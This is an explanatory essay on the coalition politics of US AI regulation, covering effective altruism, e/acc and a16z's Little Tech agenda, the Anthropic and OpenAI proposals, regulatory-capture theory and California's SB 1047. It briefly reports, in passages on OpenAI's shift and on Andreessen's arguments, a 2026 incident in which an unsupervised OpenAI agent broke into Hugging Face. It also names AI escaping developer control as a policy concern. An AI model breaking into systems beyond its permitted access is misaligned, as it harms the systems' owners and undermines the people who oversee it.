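# Political backlash against AI safety advocacy and the coalition politics of AI regulation

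## The groups in the dispute over AI regulation and what each wants

AI safety advocacy is public argument and lobbying by companies, nonprofits and individuals for rules that would prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In the United States, it grew after 2022 from a specialist concern into a fight in Congress, the state legislatures, the courts and the 2026 midterm elections. Its opponents include technology investors, some AI companies and the Trump administration. Some object to the rules, others object to the people who ask for them, and opponents often object to both.

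The disputed rules mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California and New York already require these companies to publish their safety practices. Congress had not yet enacted a federal framework in September 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. Much of the dispute is therefore about a possible federal law and whether it should preempt, or override, existing state laws.

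### The groups

Both admirers and critics treat Anthropic as the leading company on the safety side. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have legal authority to block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines that scale with the developer's global revenue. The proposal addresses four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape their developers' control, and the automation of AI research, which could worsen the other three. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

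OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants many of the same duties but stops short of the veto. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not forbid a release. If it missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position in September, after its technology, operating without human supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. The company called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills. It had previously lobbied against some of the four, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

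Other large companies worry more about the public mood. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft, Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella, were trying to counter a growing populist backlash with a more hopeful message about AI. Nvidia also has a direct stake in the law, since Anthropic and OpenAI both favour export controls on the AI chips it sells.

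Many of the safety nonprofits draw money and staff from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many adherents came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and they took jobs at the leading AI companies to work on preventing that. Some of the nonprofits want the law to require testing and disclosure, while others want development to stop. Anthropic funds Public First Action, which works with politicians of either party who support transparency rules, chip export controls and regulation of biological and cyber risks. Anthropic denies that these policies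 serve its business, arguing that they bring more scrutiny to companies like itself.

Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible because delay does more harm than good. Their online movement is called "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. Many venture investors take a similar position because they own stakes in young companies that can least afford lawyers and auditors. The Trump administration also favors speed because, according to Forlini, it fears losing ground to China and fears that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI shares have held up.

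The populist right is harder to classify because much of it supports President Trump and much of it distrusts the large technology companies. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a licensing system for developers of the most powerful models. The progressive left also distrusts the companies but talks more about concentrated wealth, biased automated decisions and lost jobs. Some progressives see talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that people already suffer.

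Child-safety groups want limits on how chatbots deal with minors. Labour unions want protection for workers whose jobs AI may change or eliminate. Neither needs an opinion on whether an AI system could escape human control. This makes them useful but unreliable allies for safety advocates, because a good enough offer on their own issue could satisfy them.

### Why the parties do not line up

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which the Institute for Security and Technology describes as bipartisan. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats,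 whose party is usually friendlier to regulation, rejected this combination of new duties for the largest developers and limits on the states within hours.

Effective altruism has critics in both parties too. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, which helps explain why Republicans target it. But the harshest criticism in Curi and Caputo's article comes from a Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company, who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

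Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether the state should regulate AI, which level of government should do it, and which harms the rules should address. In June, OpenAI supported federal regulation of severe risks, with youth protection and electricity policy left to the states. Anthropic also supports regulation, but it would let Congress override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that condition alongside Trump's request that Congress supersede state rules. A child-safety group may want state laws on chatbots and take no position on bioweapons. An investor may oppose regulation and still campaign for a federal statute, because one that overrides state laws and replaces them with little would leave AI almost unregulated.

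A legislator who votes against preemption may fear a catastrophe, or may only want to keep a home-state law on chatbots. Negotiators can exploit these different motives. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) described June talks between the White House and Congress about overriding some state AI laws in exchange for backing a bill to protect children online. The two sides had not yet reached a deal or put one into writing. Such a deal would give child-safety groups a federal law, but AI safety advocates could lose the state laws they had won.

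### Two theories about firms that ask for rules

When a company asks the government to regulate its industry, economists usually suspect that it wants protection from rivals. George Stigler made the classic case for this suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. The state has the power to compel, which no firm has, and Stigler listed what an industry might want from it: cash, barriers to new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Barriers usually benefit an industry more than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

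Stigler argued that voters put up with this because paying attention takes effort. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, but each voter lost only a little and had little reason to study the subject, while the oil companies had a very strong one. A small, concentrated group can organise, pay for campaigns and punish a legislator who refuses it. In one blatant case from the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

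People now call this regulatory capture, meaning that the regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in his article, and they find gaps in his argument. He had shown that states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, which fits his theory because trucks threatened the railways less on long routes. But these states could also have allowed heavier trucks because they were thinly populated, so the trucks endangered fewer people. Within about a decade, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, and companies were fighting new environmental rules that they clearly had not sought. The most important gap for AI is that Stigler assumed, but did not demonstrate, a conflict between private and public interests.

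From 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed costly draft regulations at the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he was surprised to find that some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains why, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the competition for one day a week. The two groups can support the same law without liking each other or even meeting.

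Sixteen years later Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, argued that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups, one to supply the moral case and the other the money. He also explained how to spot the bootlegger by reading the details of a regulation. A bootlegger would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but never a ban on drinking it. His favourite case was the 1977 clean-air law that required expensive scrubbers (devices that clean smokestack gases) on every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states were delighted because the law took away the advantage of their cleaner western competitors, and most environmental groups celebrated it too.

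In the "Baptists and bootleggers" account of the AI dispute, safety nonprofits are the Baptists, who support regulation on moral grounds, and frontier developers are the bootleggers, who support it because they would profit. NDTV reported that critics close to the White House argue the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

### A rule that served the public and a chemical company

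Even if the critics are right about the motive, that settles little, as the history of the ozone layer shows. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once used in most refrigerators and as propellants in aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there, which would let dangerous ultraviolet light reach the ground. DuPont, which owned more than half of American production capacity, resisted restrictions for years and warned about the cost to the economy, but in September 1986 it came out in support of international limits.

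Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, found two causes for DuPont's support for regulating CFCs. The first was new scientific evidence. British researchers discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont's own scientists concluded the next year that growing CFC production would deplete ozone significantly. The second was commercial. CFCs had become a commodity with thin margins, while DuPont had promising substitutes and the laboratories to develop them. The substitutes were forecast to cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and hardly any customers would pay that while CFCs stayed on sale, so DuPont needed government regulation to create a market for them.

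Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. More than 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls have since been phased out, and the WMO (2025), the United Nations' weather agency, expects the ozone layer to return to 1980s levels by the middle of this century. DuPont did stand to profit from the limits, but it would have been a mistake to oppose them in 1986 for that reason. DuPont also had a commercial motive in 1975, when it was lobbying against regulation, and that did not make Molina and Rowland's chemistry any less accurate.

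One good outcome does not justify every rule that a firm supports, as the scrubber law shows. Many rules both protect the public and favor some firms. Conversable Economist (2022) cites an example from the economist Sam Peltzman: requiring proof that a new drug is safe and effective may protect patients, but large companies can afford it far more easily than small ones. A firm's private interest in a rule is a good reason to ask whom the rule exempts and whether a cheaper one would give the same protection, but it does not settle either question.

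### Punishment or ordinary enforcement

Some disputes in 2026 center on the accusation that the government used its powers against a company because of the company's politics. That accusation covers two different charges.

Retaliation means that officials punish someone for protected speech. For example, a city retaliates if it closes a restaurant's kitchen over a cracked tile because the owner criticised the mayor in the local paper. In the United States, retaliation violates the First Amendment. Selective enforcement means that officials apply a rule to one party but not to others in the same position. If half the kitchens in town have cracked tiles and the city closes only hers, enforcement is selective. The reason may be her criticism, in which case the closure is also retaliation, but it could instead be a favour to a competitor or a shortage of inspectors.

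Officials rarely admit to either, and honest enforcement can look much the same from outside. Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. A closure in the week after the article looks bad, but much less so if the inspector scheduled the visit a month earlier. Timing is even harder to interpret with AI because one event, such as a dangerous new capability, can prompt a company's public warning and the government's action at the same time, with neither causing the other.

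Stated motives matter most for judging retaliation, which depends on why officials acted, so it is important to know whose motives they are. Curi and Caputo obtained a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026. It attacked effective altruism and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the movement's network. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The memo is strong evidence of hostility among the president's allies, but it does little to show why any agency made a particular decision.

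The main evidence of selective enforcement is how the government treated other companies whose products carry the same risk and whose conduct was similar. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their contracts, safeguards and customers differ, so the government can nearly always point to some difference between them. The argument is then about whether that difference is relevant to the risk.

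Officials with a real safety concern also tend to choose a remedy that addresses it. If a tile is dangerous, they can order the owner to replace it, but closing the owner's bookshop as well would go beyond the problem. A measure that reaches far beyond the stated risk, or hurts the company without reducing the risk, suggests another purpose, though haste and incompetence can also produce such measures. Judges apply formal legal tests to much the same facts. They can also strike down a measure because an agency skipped a required procedure, without deciding what the agency's motive was.

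## The accelerationist movement and its route into government

The first organised opposition to AI safety advocacy began in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" to his followers. According to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, he later admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost". By the summer of 2025 the White House had adopted several policies that the movement wanted, but almost none of its philosophy.

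### The e/acc texts

Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum-computing engineer at Google. He had co-founded Extropic, a startup that raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of chip for running AI models, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). In a March 2023 discussion transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that he and a few friends met in Twitter's audio chatrooms, where "we started ripping on EAs and AI safety". Bayeslord is another founder of e/acc, and "pmarca" is the handle of the investor Marc Andreessen, who endorsed the movement in print seven months later.

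The fullest early statement of the philosophy is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022) posted that July. The *Notes* start from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more energy from its surroundings. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe favours life, then intelligence, then civilisations that capture energy on a larger scale. They consider capitalism a form of intelligence because competition moves resources to the firms that find uses for them. E/acc aims to speed up this process, which they call following the "will of the universe".

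Their case against regulation draws on Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If all the members are equally fit, selection cannot raise the average. The *Notes* apply this to firms and technologies, arguing that rules slow progress by making developers more alike. They add that officials work from crude models of the economy and that information degrades as it passes up to them.

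Fisher's theorem, however, concerns reproduction, not welfare. Variance also helps a virus evolve to evade a vaccine. The inference from what the universe favours to what people ought to do is even weaker. One reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

The *Notes* are also openly post-human, professing no particular allegiance to biological life and expecting consciousness to move to non-biological materials to reach the stars. Critics often take this as indifference to human extinction. That is unfair to the founders, because Asparouhova reports that both Jezos and bayeslord repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord called valuable "reliability engineering". The subculture started out politically mixed, with its members splitting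 about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll.

### The investors' version

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME. In the spring of 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months, and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the alarm a moral panic. He wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

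In October 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) endorsed accelerationism by name and listed @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord first among its "patron saints". It described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

But Andreessen left out most of the cosmology. The hoped-for future in the *Notes* has minds that are no longer human, while his manifesto calls for 50 billion humans, with machines that work for them. His reasons for speed are cheaper goods, higher wages and national strength, none of which depends on thermodynamics. He described techno-optimism as a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) disputed this in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and within a year Andreessen had a political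 programme.

Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda* on July 5, 2024. "Little Tech" is their name for startups, as opposed to the large incumbents. The agenda does not mention the accelerationist idea of a will of the universe. It criticises investigations of cryptocurrency firms, blocked acquisitions and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they said would kill venture capital (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They promised to support any politician who supported startups and to oppose any who did not, regardless of party.

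Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that effective altruism and e/acc both use shallow philosophy to justify the technology industry's old impulses. That may well be true of some of the investors, but it doesn't refute their arguments.

### The arguments for speed

Andreessen makes a moral argument in the manifesto that any slowing of AI will cause preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. He cites nuclear power as a precedent. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and Andreessen blames the failure to build them on the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. He adds that the public would bear most of the economic cost of delaying AI. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about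 2% of the value they create, so a delay that costs a developer $1 million could cost everyone else $49 million.

Safety advocates should count those deaths, but accelerationists should also count the deaths a delay might prevent. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold rises only to about 0.4 points. So the dispute is mainly about whether the danger exists and whether a delay would reduce it. Many of the proposed rules, such as requiring companies to publish a safety plan, would also do little to delay benefits like new cancer drugs.

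Andreessen answers that the danger is imaginary. He argues that an AI system is code with no goals of its own, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He asks what testable hypothesis people worried about AI have. In notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs points out that a few pages earlier Andreessen had promised every child an AI tutor with infinite compassion. A system can also do things its owners never intended without being alive, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed in 2026. That incident was far less serious than human extinction, but it is the sort of observation Andreessen was asking for.

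The argument about concentrated power is better. Andreessen borrows Yandle's model of Baptists and bootleggers and argues that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are sincere and right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Its supporters promised to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger. Verdon worries about the state as much as the companies. He wants artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what a human mind can) to stay beyond the control of any single corporation or government. A future authoritarian could inherit an office that decides who may build AI, and would be tempted to use it.

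Andreessen does not show that the banks would have been smaller without Dodd-Frank. A costly rule protects large companies from small ones only if it applies to the small ones, and Anthropic's proposal exempts developers below its revenue and research-spending thresholds. Repealing every rule would not spread power around either, because very few firms can pay to train a frontier model. Some of the enforcement that startups complain about also has little to do with incumbents. Tech Policy Press cites Federal Trade Commission cases over deceptive claims about AI products, and argues that the Little Tech agenda would protect a16z's portfolio from that kind of scrutiny. Andreessen's argument is still a sound objection to licences that officials can refuse, but it is much weaker against duties to test and disclose.

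Accelerationists prefer to rely on open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Outsiders can then inspect it, startups can build on it without permission, and no company or government can switch it off for everyone. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), written by two of a16z's policy staff, argues that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development, much as it punishes people who commit fraud rather than the companies that make the word processors they use.

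This works when a court can deal with the harm afterwards, but it works badly for an engineered virus, because prosecution would come too late and the developer cannot recall the weights or stop users from training away the safeguards. How close open models are to helping someone make such a virus is an empirical question. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of Biden's Commerce Department, found too little evidence to restrict open models and recommended monitoring them instead. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024, but it needs to be revisited as models improve.

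Accelerationists also invoke competition with China. The manifesto warns that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals, and in a July 2023 podcast covered by Fortune (2023), Andreessen discussed the possibility that AI would bring about an authoritarian hellscape. The argument is that if the United States stops and China does not, the world gets the same technology a little later with a worse government in charge of it. This is hard to answer as an argument against a unilateral American pause. It is weaker against audits and incident reports, which take little time, and it fails if nobody can control the most advanced systems, because then it hardly matters who builds them first. It also conflicts with the case for open models, since an American company that publishes its weights gives them to Chinese developers too. Supporters of open models usually reply that the rest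 of the world would otherwise build on Chinese models.

Lastly, Andreessen appeals to history. Electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics, and civilisation survived them. He concedes that many technologies had bad effects and that a panic can contain a legitimate concern. Jacobs asks where the correct predictions of harm appear in the archive of failed predictions that Andreessen relies on. One such prediction was the warning about CFCs by the chemists Molina and Rowland.

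Asparouhova also notes that engineers promoted earlier technologies while outsiders worried about them, whereas many of the people worried about AI are building it. Andreessen explains this with John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. That could be true of a few executives, but it is a guess about their motives, and Andreessen could make the same guess even if they were right about the risks.

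### From the campaign to the AI Action Plan

President Biden signed an executive order on AI two weeks after the manifesto appeared. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump promised that December to cancel the order, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024.

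Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on July 16, 2024, in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden*, that compared the candidates on startups, cryptocurrency, AI and taxes. Trump had promised the repeal seven months earlier, so they did not talk him into it. AI was only one of their reasons, as the list of complaints in their agenda shows. By Andreessen's own later account, Biden officials told him in a private meeting that the government would allow only a few large companies to develop advanced AI.

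After the election, the alliance supplied the new administration with staff as well as arguments. Trump chose the investor David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at a16z, as a senior policy adviser on AI. By January 2, 2025, Clark (2025) had published an article titled *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0*.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order that asked for an action plan within 180 days. The revocation ended the reporting duty for the largest models, but it did not close the AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body that Biden's administration set up. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

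Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. Britain had started the summit series in November 2023 with a conference on AI safety. Vance said that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that hand-wringing would not win the AI future. He objected to European rules on American technology companies. He also made the Little Tech argument, saying that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

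The administration then invited advice on its AI Action Plan. a16z asked for a framework that would put American competitiveness first and let startups compete with larger companies, and warned that the alternative was to surrender leadership to China. The plan, published on July 23, 2025, gave accelerationists much of what they wanted. It recommended fewer federal rules, faster permits for data centers, support for open models, and less federal AI money for states with burdensome AI laws.

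It also contained a good deal that safety advocates had been requesting for years:

- research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on keeping AI systems under control and on making them robust to attack;
- federal evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons;
- screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen;
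- tighter enforcement of export controls on AI chips.

Anthropic welcomed the plan's research, testing and biosecurity measures. It also said the country still needed a transparency law for frontier developers, and it criticised the administration's decision that month to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The plan put no binding safety duties on frontier developers. Safety advocates still got more from it than one would have expected from the Paris speech, probably because officials who think AI will decide a contest with China have their own reasons to want to know what it can do.

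The accelerationists seem to deserve only part of the credit for this. They brought arguments, money and staff, and Vance's line about incumbents is hard to imagine without them. But many Republicans opposed new business regulation long before e/acc existed, and Trump had promised the repeal before the investors endorsed him. A16z probably added a reason for deregulation that sounded like a defence of the underdog.

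### The technology right and the populist right

The alliance was divided over immigration before Trump took office. The Little Tech agenda calls for more high-skilled immigration, which most of Trump's populist supporters oppose. When Trump appointed Krishnan in December 2024, the activist Laura Loomer attacked him for favouring more green cards for skilled workers. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also attacked the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire engineers from abroad, while Elon Musk defended it. Trump sided with Musk at the time, but in September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications.

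Vance tried to keep the two sides together. At a conference that a16z hosted in Washington in March 2025, he described himself as a proud member of both tribes and argued that both should oppose cheap labour because it hurt workers and let companies put off innovation. The argument was clever when applied to factories, but it did little to address the concerns of people who expected AI itself to be the cheap labour.

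Senator Josh Hawley, one of the populists, told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that AI threatened working people and that its leading builders held a transhumanist creed of surpassing human limits that was incompatible with American ideals. The investors had left most of that creed out of their own texts, but the populists recognized it anyway. Later that month Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing. In October Bannon signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, which put him closer to the safety nonprofits than to the White House on this question.

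In 2026 the quarrel spread well beyond Washington. Holmes (2026), in the Japanese magazine *Toyo Keizai*, attributed a deepening split between MAGA and the technology right to the strain that AI data centers put on the power supply. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) identified Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who helped organise the rally before the January 6 riot, as one of the most prominent conservatives opposing them. By September the division was plain enough for conservatives to debate AI regulation in public in Dallas, which Smith (2026) reported under the headline *AI loses a Dallas debate*. The columnist Ezra Klein had predicted something like this in October 2023, when he wrote that the accelerationists' contempt for much of society would "turn people against the politics and policies of growth" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Electricity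 bills probably contributed more to the backlash than this contempt did.

The two camps also disagree about selling advanced chips to China. In *The MAGA Crackup Is Here*, an opinion piece hostile to the technology right, Woodhouse argues that Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pushed Trump to loosen controls on the sales, and places Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the opposing camp. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. Populists who voted for Trump because of what Chinese imports did to American factories see no sense in selling China America's most valuable product. Woodhouse nonetheless thinks Sacks is motivated less by money than by a wish to play a heroic part in a great transformation. That wish is about as close as anyone in the administration came to the spirit of the *Notes*.

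AI did not cause most of the Republican infighting that followed the November 2026 midterms. Bannon spoke of a civil war inside the party, but HeadTopics' *Republicans feud over MAGA's meaning after midterm losses and Iran war* attributes the conflict mainly to the war in Iran and the cost of living. The populists also remain separate from the safety advocates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) still lists "MAGA Populists" and "AI Safety" as different factions, and populists who allied with safety advocates over power bills or jobs have no particular reason to support them on bioweapons.

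## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

While the accelerationist investors were moving towards Trump, the biggest legislative fight of 2024 over AI safety was among Democrats in California. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, admitted in an August letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that she had not expected the bill to move quickly. By then several large AI companies and some California Democrats in Congress were trying to stop it. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29.

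### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. The most advanced models of June 2024 had used about a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), so the bill was aimed at models that companies were expected to build next.

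SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm". The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity were included. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

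Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, it had to assess the model and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

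The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar developers.

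Employees could report to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and the company could not punish them for it. The protection extended to warnings that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

### The August amendments

The version Wiener's opponents attacked through the summer was stricter. It created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would issue guidance, accredit auditors and charge developers fees. A senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. Developers and cloud providers also had to publish uniform prices, a requirement with no obvious connection to catastrophic risk.

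On July 23, Anthropic (2024) refused to support that version and listed the changes it would need to do so. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities, so the company doubted that a new state office would know which precautions worked. It proposed that the state let developers write their own plans, punish them for lying about the plans, and hold them liable if a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe.

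Although Anthropic asked for a lighter bill, it argued for a demanding standard of liability. It wrote that when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, courts rightly do not hold the manufacturer liable, because it could not have prevented the misuse. Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train its system to refuse, and so has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

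Wiener accepted much of this on August 15. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, shows that the amendments removed the new office, the perjury clause and the price rule. Some of the office's powers moved to an existing agency, which could now issue binding rules for auditors. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance". Civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat, and Wiener added a permanent $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Anthropic had also asked for 15 days to report incidents, an end to the identity checks on large cloud customers and the removal of the catch-all clause, but got none of these.

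In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between its own proposal and the original. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. He still worried that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm occurred. He also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, because they had recognized the drawbacks of its less essential provisions only very late. The letter helped Wiener, but it was much weaker than an endorsement.

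### The two coalitions

Three organisations sponsored Wiener's bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which worked on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigned on economic policy. The registered supporters in June included many small AI safety organisations and start-ups, along with the state council of the Service Employees International Union. SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, and more than a hundred people in the film industry later urged Newsom to sign the bill. Actors had spent the previous year fighting studios over digital replicas, so they already had a reason to distrust AI companies, though SB 1047 did not cover replicas.

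Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI and had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, also supported the bill, calling the decision "a tough call", according to KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster. His support gave Wiener an ally whom few Democrats wanted by August 2024.

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) said little about how the bill's duties would work. It argued that weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that state laws would become a patchwork and drive engineers out of California. It cited Biden's executive order and the new AI Safety Institute as evidence that the federal government was already acting. Five months later, Trump revoked the order. OpenAI could not have known that in August, but the revocation shows the risk of giving up a state statute for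 a federal policy that the next president can cancel. In Anthropic's letter, Amodei agreed in theory with the argument for federal regulation but expected Congress not to act in time.

Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and asked for a veto. The start-up investor Y Combinator and many founders also opposed the bill. The registered opponents in June were mainly trade associations, and a few, such as the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Land Title Association, had no visible connection with frontier AI. Business groups often sign a state chamber's letter together, so a group's signature is weak evidence of how much its members cared.

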